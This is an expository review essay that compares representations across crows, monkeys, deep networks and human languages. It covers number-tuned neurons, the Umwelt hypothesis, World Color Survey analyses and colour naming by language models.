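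In monkeys, some neurons respond most strongly to a particular *numerosity*, the number of items in a set. A neuron that prefers three items responds less to two or four, and still less to one or five. Ditz and Nieder (2015), in *Neurons selective to the number of visual items*, looked for such neurons in two crows. Each crow saw a group of one to five dots, waited one second, and then saw another group. It had to peck if both groups had the same number of dots. One crow was right 74% of the time and the other 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

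More dots usually cover more area, so a crow could succeed without tracking number. Ditz and Nieder therefore included displays in which the total area, density or total circumference of the dots stayed the same as the number changed. They counted a neuron as tuned to number only if number significantly affected its activity and the type of display didn't. Of 499 neurons in the NCL, 98 met both criteria. When the crows made mistakes, these neurons' responses to their preferred number fell to 71% of the usual level, which suggests that the crows relied on them.

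The tuning curves were also more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, though the difference in fit was small (0.78 against 0.75 on a linear scale). Their width was about the same at every number on the logarithmic scale, but not on the linear one. This is Weber's law, as in *E. coli*. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* reports the same pattern in neurons from people, monkeys and crows.

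Animals can have neurons tuned to number without being trained on number. *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity* (Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues, 2018) describes two other crows that were trained to match the colour of dots. When all the dots were black, the crows were right only 52% of the time, so they weren't using number. Even so, 48 of the 403 neurons recorded, or 12%, were tuned to number. Shuffling the recordings reduced this to about 1%, so chance explains few of these neurons. In two brain areas of untrained monkeys, 13% and 14% of neurons were tuned to number.

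The feature appears in only some parts of the brain, though. Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, found hardly any number-tuned neurons in the hippocampus of crows that had many in the NCL.

Crows and monkeys could have represented number differently, for example with neurons that all become more active as the number of items increases. Ditz and Nieder suggest that both lineages evolved neurons with preferred numbers because this code works better. But they also mention that birds and mammals have similar small circuits in some brain areas, perhaps inherited from their common ancestor, and that these circuits could make number tuning easy to produce. The case for independent evolution is therefore stronger for the brain regions than for the circuits inside them.

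### Number in networks that have learned nothing

In 2019 Nasr and colleagues reported number-tuned units in a network trained only to classify objects in photographs. They showed the network 336 images of between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes, and applied much the same test as in the crow study. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 9.6% passed, and their tuning curves looked like those of monkey neurons. Learning to classify natural images seemed to have been enough to produce a sense of number.

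Later work cast doubt on this explanation. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained network, which destroyed what it had learned, and still found units tuned to number. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) gave random weights to the network design that Nasr and colleagues used and found that 12.8% of units passed the test for number tuning, more than in the trained network.

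*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes a simple mechanism that both studies of number units proposed. Some units become more active as the number of dots rises, others become less active, and a later unit adds them up. Here is an invented example:

| | 1 dot | 4 dots | 16 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Falling unit | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
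| Sum above a threshold of 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last row shows a unit that responds most strongly to four dots. Units whose responses rise or fall as dots are added need no training. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image, so each extra dot activates more copies of a filter, and random weights make some units respond more and others less.

Zhang and Wu also argued that the number units appeared because too little data was used. Nasr and colleagues had tested the network with seven images for each combination of number and display type. With 20, only about 2% of the trained network's units qualified as number units, and with 80, none did. One reason is that a number unit must show no significant effect of display type, and with enough images even a tiny effect becomes significant. The units therefore respond to more than number, but the network may still contain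 information about number. The studies of crows used a similar test, so some of the crows' neurons may also be less specific to number than they seem.

However, when Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to recognise the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed the test with 100 images per combination. Even this network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size than in training.

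Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, tested what training adds. They used the combined activity of many units to judge which of two groups had more dots. Training barely changed the accuracy, which was 84.5% for an untrained network and 85.4% for a trained one.

They then tested a harder task, judging which group had the higher *proportion* of white dots. If one group has 6 white dots out of 12 and another has 4 out of 6, the first has more white dots but the second has the higher proportion. When number and proportion conflicted like this, the untrained network was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and the trained one 60.6%. Young children also do badly when the two cues conflict, and improve with age. In all 12 designs that Cho and colleagues examined, training made the representations of number and proportion more distinct.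 Training without labels or on artificial images did the same, so learning from natural scenes isn't essential.

Dots on a plain background are also an unusually easy case. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared trained and untrained versions of one network and found that the coding of number across groups of units depended on training when the images were real-world scenes.

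The untrained networks weaken the environmental explanation of number tuning. They have never had to predict anything, so prediction can't have forced them to capture a regularity of the world. Their number units must come from the architecture, the dot images and the test for tuning. Finding number units in a trained network therefore isn't evidence that learning about the world produces them.

The result also suggests a simpler explanation for the number tuning in crows and monkeys. If almost any visual system that pools similar detectors across a scene develops rough number tuning as a by-product, both lineages could have it without evolution having selected for it in either. This would fit evidence that chicks can tell numbers apart within hours of hatching. Wagener and colleagues suggest recording from young crows when their eyes first open to see whether the tuning is already there.

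The environment could still explain why animals keep and use the feature, since many species spontaneously choose the larger of two amounts of food. Evolution or learning may also improve it. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that untrained units respond less consistently than trained ones and mostly prefer the smallest or largest numbers, unlike real neurons. The difference in preferred numbers is smaller for crows. In Ditz and Nieder's study, 60% of the tuned neurons preferred one or five, the smallest and largest numbers shown, although some that preferred five might have preferred a larger number if the crows had seen one.

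### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that researchers should pay as much attention to why different systems disagree as to why they agree, which has been the main question so far. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for instance, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red.

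According to the hypothesis, what a system represents depends on its senses, possible actions, goals, resources and surroundings. Two systems' representations align to the extent that these factors overlap. Networks also have an Umwelt, which comes from their architecture, training data and objective.

Bosch and colleagues contrast the Umwelt hypothesis with Universality, their name for the Platonic representation hypothesis and similar views. One version of Universality is named after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which all happy families are alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. It holds that good representations are alike and that any difference is an error peculiar to one system. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, a difference can be a good solution to a different problem. A hunting animal may need sharp vision, but an animal escaping a predator may do better with a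 blurry image that takes less time and energy to process.

Mice, people and neural networks all have oriented edge detectors. These detectors could be part of the best description of the world, or they could just be useful to any system that has to describe natural images with limited resources. Because edge detectors fit both explanations, the differences between these systems are more informative.

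### Are the differences errors or adaptations?

Some differences between species are plainly adaptations. Bogong moths have neurons that help them steer by the stars, and some migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Bosch and colleagues add that species sharing an environment can still differ, so the environment alone doesn't determine what an animal represents.

This is strong evidence that not every unshared feature is a mistake, but few people would claim otherwise about animals with different senses. Even Huh and colleagues limit their claim to information that systems share. They suggest that networks resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data, which is close to what Bosch and colleagues think. The two groups disagree mainly about what happens as systems improve. Huh and colleagues expect the remaining differences to shrink, while Bosch and colleagues think a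 bee with a bigger brain and more experience still wouldn't see the world as people do.

People also differ from each other in systematic ways. Some are colour-blind. Learning to read can create a brain region that responds to written words, and extensive childhood experience with Pokémon can have a similar effect. The last two examples show that experience shapes representations. It is less clear that all these differences are adaptive, since colour blindness seems more like a missing sense than a specialisation.

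The best-known difference between people and networks is how much they rely on texture. When researchers give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people nearly always go by shape and call it a cat, while many image classifiers go by texture and label it an elephant. Bosch and colleagues describe this bias in "most classically trained" networks, a qualification that matters because newer models have narrowed the gap. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that their largest model followed shape in 87% of its choices, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most earlier models.

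Reliance on texture isn't a permanent difference between networks and people, and both the Universality and Umwelt hypotheses can explain why it has shrunk. A bigger model trained on more data became more like people, as Universality predicts. But Lu and colleagues (2025) also made networks rely more on shape by imitating how human vision develops from infancy, when babies see the world as blurry and low in contrast. This changed what the networks experienced, so it fits the Umwelt hypothesis.

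*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared people's judgements of how similar objects are with the representations of one image classifier. People relied mainly on meaning, such as whether both objects were animals, while the network relied mainly on visual properties. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to name, but on closer comparison they only roughly matched the human ones.

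Bosch and colleagues also point out that models rarely reach the noise ceiling, so the models miss something that people's brains have in common. They add that better performance doesn't always bring a closer match to the brain. This conflicts with the language results of Schrimpf and colleagues, in which the most powerful models matched the brain best, so the relationship may depend on the type or era of the models.

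One of their examples supports the opposing view. They class differences between networks that started from different random weights as systematic, but such networks can have the same data, task and architecture. The networks' constraints then overlap almost completely, so the hypothesis ought to predict that they align. Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned different features for the same card task by chance, not through adaptation.

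### Could the hypothesis fail?

The Umwelt hypothesis could end up explaining every result, because one can attribute alignment between two systems to overlapping constraints and a lack of alignment to different ones. Bosch and colleagues make this easier by allowing constraints to overlap "on a deeper structural level" even when they look different. They also accept that some features may be universal, such as the presence of solid obstacles, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echoes. Wentworth's hypothesis has a similar problem with weak agents.

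To test the Umwelt hypothesis, researchers would have to measure the constraints first and predict the alignment from them. Bosch and colleagues propose mapping clusters of systems with similar representations and finding out which constraints separate them. They suspect that existing networks match human brains because developers have given them a human Umwelt, with photographs people took, categories people named and architectures partly inspired by the brain. If so, the networks should match people better than they match other animals, and networks whose training is less shaped by people should fall into other clusters.

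They suggest several ways to look for such clusters:

- train networks on other senses, such as smell or echolocation, and compare them with the animals that use those senses
- give networks bodies, or limits on energy and wiring like those of brains
- study designs other than the usual convolutional networks and transformers
- record brains during active behaviour, since most large datasets come from people who lie still and look at one point
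- choose images on which models disagree, and use measures that are less able to hide differences

The last two are directly relevant to Chen and Bonner's result. Their brain recordings came from people who kept their eyes fixed on photographs of a fairly small range of subjects, and they calculated both scores with flexible linear maps. They got similar results when they matched single components one to one, so the maps' flexibility probably isn't the main cause. But Bosch and colleagues cite work in which networks that accurately predicted brain responses to natural scenes did badly on artificial images.

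A good test of the Umwelt hypothesis would train networks of increasing size on what a bee sees, with tasks that matter to a bee, and compare them with human brains on images that both can process. If the largest networks matched human brains as well as networks trained on photographs taken by people do, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If they improved at the bee's tasks without becoming more like human brains, the remaining differences would be hard to dismiss as errors.

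## Colour words across human languages

Most people have very similar eyes, but their languages divide up colours differently. Old Japanese, for example, had one word, *ao(i)*, for both green and blue, while modern Japanese has a separate word for each. Colour naming is the best-measured test of whether people in different cultures form the same categories, because researchers can show the same coloured chips to speakers of any language.

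### From twenty languages to the World Color Survey

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that the basic colour words of every language come from a shared set of 11 categories. In English these are black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. They also claimed that languages acquire the categories in a partly fixed order, with dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, and then the rest.

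Their evidence came from speakers of 20 languages, and critics soon pointed out its weaknesses. Seventeen of the languages were written languages of industrialised societies. Berlin and Kay tested only one speaker of most languages, and all the speakers lived around San Francisco and also spoke English. The similarities could therefore have come from contact between cultures rather than arisen independently.

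The World Color Survey, which began in 1976, was meant to fix this. Linguist-missionaries interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, usually where the speakers lived (Kay and Cook, 2015, *World Color Survey*). They averaged 24 people per language and looked for people who spoke no other language. Each person named the colour of 330 chips, shown one at a time in a fixed random order. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white. Each person then looked at all the chips together and pointed to the best example of each basic colour word.

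### Centres and boundaries

People easily see clusters in random points, so looking at maps of colour words isn't a reliable test for universals. The anthropologist John Lucy made a related objection to work in Berlin and Kay's tradition. When researchers identify a category, he wrote, "it is really the investigator who decides which 'color' it will count as". If he is right, the universals are a measurement artefact.

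Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, tested whether colour words from different languages cluster together, using a method that doesn't require anyone to match up the words. They found the centre of each colour word by averaging the positions of the colour chips that people gave that name in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two similar colours roughly matches how different they look. For each word, they found the nearest word in every other language and added up the distances. A low total means that the words cluster together.

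To estimate the total expected by chance, Kay and Regier rotated each language's centres around the colour circle by a random amount. This preserves the spacing of the words within a language but destroys any agreement between languages. They did this 1,000 times, and the real total was lower than all the random totals. The centres were also closer to those of Berlin and Kay's original languages than chance would explain, even when Kay and Regier compared them only with the written languages.

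An average of 153 speakers' centres fell on each of the 11 chips at the centres of the English colour words, compared with 61 on each of the other chips. But this is only a statistical tendency, weaker than the original claim about all languages. Languages in the survey have between 3 and 11 major colour words, and most use one word for green and blue. Almost none has separate words for pink and orange.

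Boundaries can also differ considerably. According to Kay and Cook, however, a separate analysis by Lindsey and Brown (2006) found that speakers of these languages tend to put boundaries in the same places as English speakers but have fewer. Another analysis found that a few naming patterns recur among speakers of many languages and that speakers of the same language often follow different ones, so a language's colour system is partly an average over speakers who name colours differently.

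### The relativist case

Relativists hold that colour categories are mainly conventions of particular languages. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes two languages that they often cite. The Zuni word for yellow also covers orange. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, one word covers most of green and blue, and another covers parts of green, yellow and orange.

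Differences in colour words are associated with differences in memory. When relying on memory, Berinmo speakers distinguish two colours better if a Berinmo colour boundary separates them, but an English boundary doesn't help. English speakers show the reverse pattern.

Kay and Cook reply that, in more detailed analyses, Berinmo and Zuni both fit the universal tendencies, although a few other languages don't. Their reply concerns naming, so it doesn't explain the memory results. Shared perception and local words could both affect memory. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) cite a model that accounts for such memory effects by combining one universal colour space with each language's colour categories.

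The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are a harder case. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) report in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* that Hadza speakers left many colour chips unnamed and agreed on few of the others. Yet the researchers found early forms of the categories common in other languages in how different individuals used their words.

*New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* objects that the chips in the Hadza study varied greatly in saturation (vividness), which could have affected the naming patterns. Lindsey and colleagues accept that saturation is related to naming but say this doesn't undermine their conclusions. The World Color Survey has a similar problem, because it used the most vivid chip available for each hue and lightness, and some of these are much more vivid than others.

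### Compressing colours into words

Zaslavsky and colleagues offer an explanation of why vocabularies are both similar and different. They propose that languages compress colours into words efficiently, in the sense of the *information bottleneck*, a method for keeping only the useful part of some information. A good vocabulary in this sense minimises

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

M is the speaker's idea of a colour, which is slightly blurred because perception is imprecise. W is the word, and U is the colour itself. The first mutual information is the vocabulary's *complexity*, the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's idea. The second is its *accuracy*, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

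For example, suppose people need to mention red, orange, green and blue equally often. Someone thinking of red gives it a probability of 80% and orange 20%, and someone thinking of orange does the reverse. Green and blue blur into each other in the same way. Here are four possible vocabularies:

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
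| Red with orange, green with blue | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Red with green, orange with blue | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.44 |
| Four words | 2 bits | 1.28 bits | −0.56 |

Both two-word vocabularies have the same complexity, but the words are much more informative when they group similar colours. Hearing the word for red and orange leaves a listener with only two colours to consider, while hearing the word for red and green leaves all four, because the speaker's idea of red includes some orange and their idea of green includes some blue.

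Four words are the best of these options only if β is above about 3.6. But if speakers can choose their words partly at random, starting to separate red from orange becomes worthwhile once β passes about 2.8. At first the new words overlap heavily, and they become more distinct as β rises. The theory therefore predicts that new categories appear with blurred boundaries, in parts of colour space where speakers disagree about names.

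Agarabi, from Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, from Ivory Coast, have similar colour systems with six major categories, but Dyimini speakers agree much more on what counts as blue than Agarabi speakers do.

### How close languages come to the optimum

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to the survey data and to English. They represented each idea of a colour as a blurred region of CIELAB space and found the value of β that best fit each language. The average was 1.03. At any value of 1 or less, the optimal system would use a single word for all colours, so accuracy seems to count only slightly more than simplicity in colour naming. The languages fell short of the theoretical optimum by an average of 0.18 bits.

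To test whether any sensible vocabulary would be equally efficient, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting all its colour categories along the hue dimension. They found that 93% of the real languages were more efficient than all of their altered versions, and the rest were more efficient than most of theirs.

The theory also fits the details of naming better than an earlier one that measured complexity by the number of words. On a scale where 0 means identical naming patterns, the average difference between a language and its predicted optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. The two theories did about equally well when compared only on the most common name for each chip, so the newer theory's advantage comes from predicting how people disagree about what to call a chip.

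It makes one important error in predicting that yellow should appear before black, white and red. The simplest languages in the survey have categories for black, white and red but no dominant yellow. The error remained when the researchers treated all colours as equally important to talk about, so it may come from the uneven spacing of the chips in CIELAB space.

### Perception, surroundings, need and contact

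The most efficient colour vocabulary depends on how colours look to people and which colours they need to mention, so efficiency alone doesn't explain why languages divide colours in similar ways.

The evidence for *perception* is the strongest. Shifting the categories makes a language less efficient because the real categories fit the irregular shape of human colour space. Zaslavsky and colleagues also cite research finding that babies who can't yet speak distinguish colours along lines similar to common patterns in the survey. Kay and Cook describe a simulation in which artificial speakers developed naming systems like those in the survey when the only human trait built into them was how well people can tell neighbouring hues apart.

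However, people inherited their colour vision from common ancestors, which partly explains this agreement. It can't show that a very different species would find the same categories.

The *colours in people's surroundings* seem to explain less. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated how often people mention each colour from how often it appears on objects in photographs. These estimates fitted real naming patterns about as badly as assuming all colours matter equally. The photographs may be a poor guide, since the resulting estimates for black and white were implausibly low.

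Sunlight is another possible influence. Languages with a single word for green and blue are more common where ultraviolet light is strong, and some researchers have suggested that this is because sunlight yellows the lens of the eye, making blue harder to distinguish. In *Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages*, Hardy, Werner and colleagues (2023) reject this explanation because the visual system compensates for such changes. In an earlier experiment, adults with an average age of 74 used the word "blue" as much as those with an average age of 23, despite their much cloudier or yellower eyes. But Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how lenses age in very sunny places.

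They think *communicative need* is a better explanation. People with more manufactured and traded goods more often have to distinguish objects by colour alone. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors* (2021), Twomey, Roberts and colleagues estimated this need in 130 languages and found it was 30 times as great for some regions of colour space as for others.

Estimates of need reduce the average difference between the bottleneck theory's predictions and real naming patterns from 0.39 to 0.18. But Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated need from the colour words themselves, which is partly circular. They reduced this problem by testing the theory on languages they had left out of the estimate. Counting how often people mention each colour in everyday conversation would be a more independent test.

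*Contact* between cultures is harder to rule out. The survey covers many language families, so recent borrowing is unlikely to explain all the agreement, but unrelated languages can still influence each other. Nafaanra, spoken in Ghana and Ivory Coast, had a single word for green, blue and dark colours in 1978 and now has separate words for green and blue. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* reports that its colour naming stayed close to the optimum throughout, which would be unlikely if the categories had drifted at random. This supports the efficiency theory, but English is Ghana's official language, so speakers may have borrowed an efficient way to divide the colours.

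*Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) reports that a language's existing colour words constrain how its colour vocabulary develops, even when this isn't an adaptation to any need. Two languages whose speakers have the same eyes and the same needs could therefore end up with different efficient colour vocabularies.

### Colour naming by language models

A language model has no eyes, so it could in principle show whether colour categories need human vision. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the red, green and blue values of each survey chip and asked them to choose one of 14 English colour words. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English naming, but many others matched it poorly. Some produced naming systems closer to that of Mayoruna, a language of Peru, than to that of English.

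The model's good results could have come from copying English usage, so Imel and Zaslavsky also tested it with made-up words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". They adapted an earlier experiment in which people learned random colour categories and passed them on to new learners. They gave the model a few examples of each word, and it then labelled all 330 chips. They repeated this for up to 13 generations, using a random sample of the model's answers as the examples for the next generation. The prompts called the numbers "features" and never mentioned colour.

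All four models in the main experiment turned the random categories into more efficient ones that were more like those of human languages. Gemini's final systems covered a range of complexity similar to that of human languages, while the other three models produced simpler systems. Smaller models nearly always ended up with a single word for all colours.

A simple program that gives each chip the label of the nearest example would also produce tidy categories. With 14 words, Gemini's systems were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, but the other three models' systems were less human-like than the program's. Shifting the categories along the hue dimension made Gemini's systems clearly worse, while the results for the other models were inconclusive.

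Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and aren't merely imitating their training data. The made-up words rule out the simplest kind of copying. But Gemini could have recognised the numbers as colour values and used what it had learned from human text about which colours look alike. That could also be why it did better than the nearest-example program, which had only the numbers to work with.

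Two other results fit this explanation. The best models were much worse at naming colours from CIELAB coordinates than from red, green and blue values, although CIELAB coordinates match human perception better. Gemini also had trouble with categories of circles described by pairs of numbers, so the researchers showed it pictures instead. They suggest that text online probably doesn't connect such numbers with how circles look. Online text often does connect numbers with how colours look. For example, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) draws on a website where users have given colours names such as "garden's darkest night".

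Models that process images have the same problem, because they also learn from text. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five of them and found that they named typical colours well but did much worse on less typical ones. Of the nine languages tested, the models did best in English and Chinese, which the paper attributes to imbalances in the training data. A model's language component also affected its colour naming, independently of how the model processed images.

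Giving each colour a single label also leaves out part of how people categorise colours. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that human colour categories blend into each other and vary in size, with green covering much more of colour space than yellow. A model could match people's most likely word for every chip and still disagree with them about borderline colours.

Networks that develop colour words among themselves are a better test of whether human text is necessary. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2024) describes simulated neural networks that learned words from earlier generations and used them to communicate. Their vocabularies became efficient and similar to human ones, but the result was less clear when the networks only learned or only communicated. This suggests that the pressures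 of learning and using a language can produce human-like categories without examples of human colour words. But the measure of efficiency relies on a model of how colours look to people, so it can't show which categories would suit a different kind of eye.
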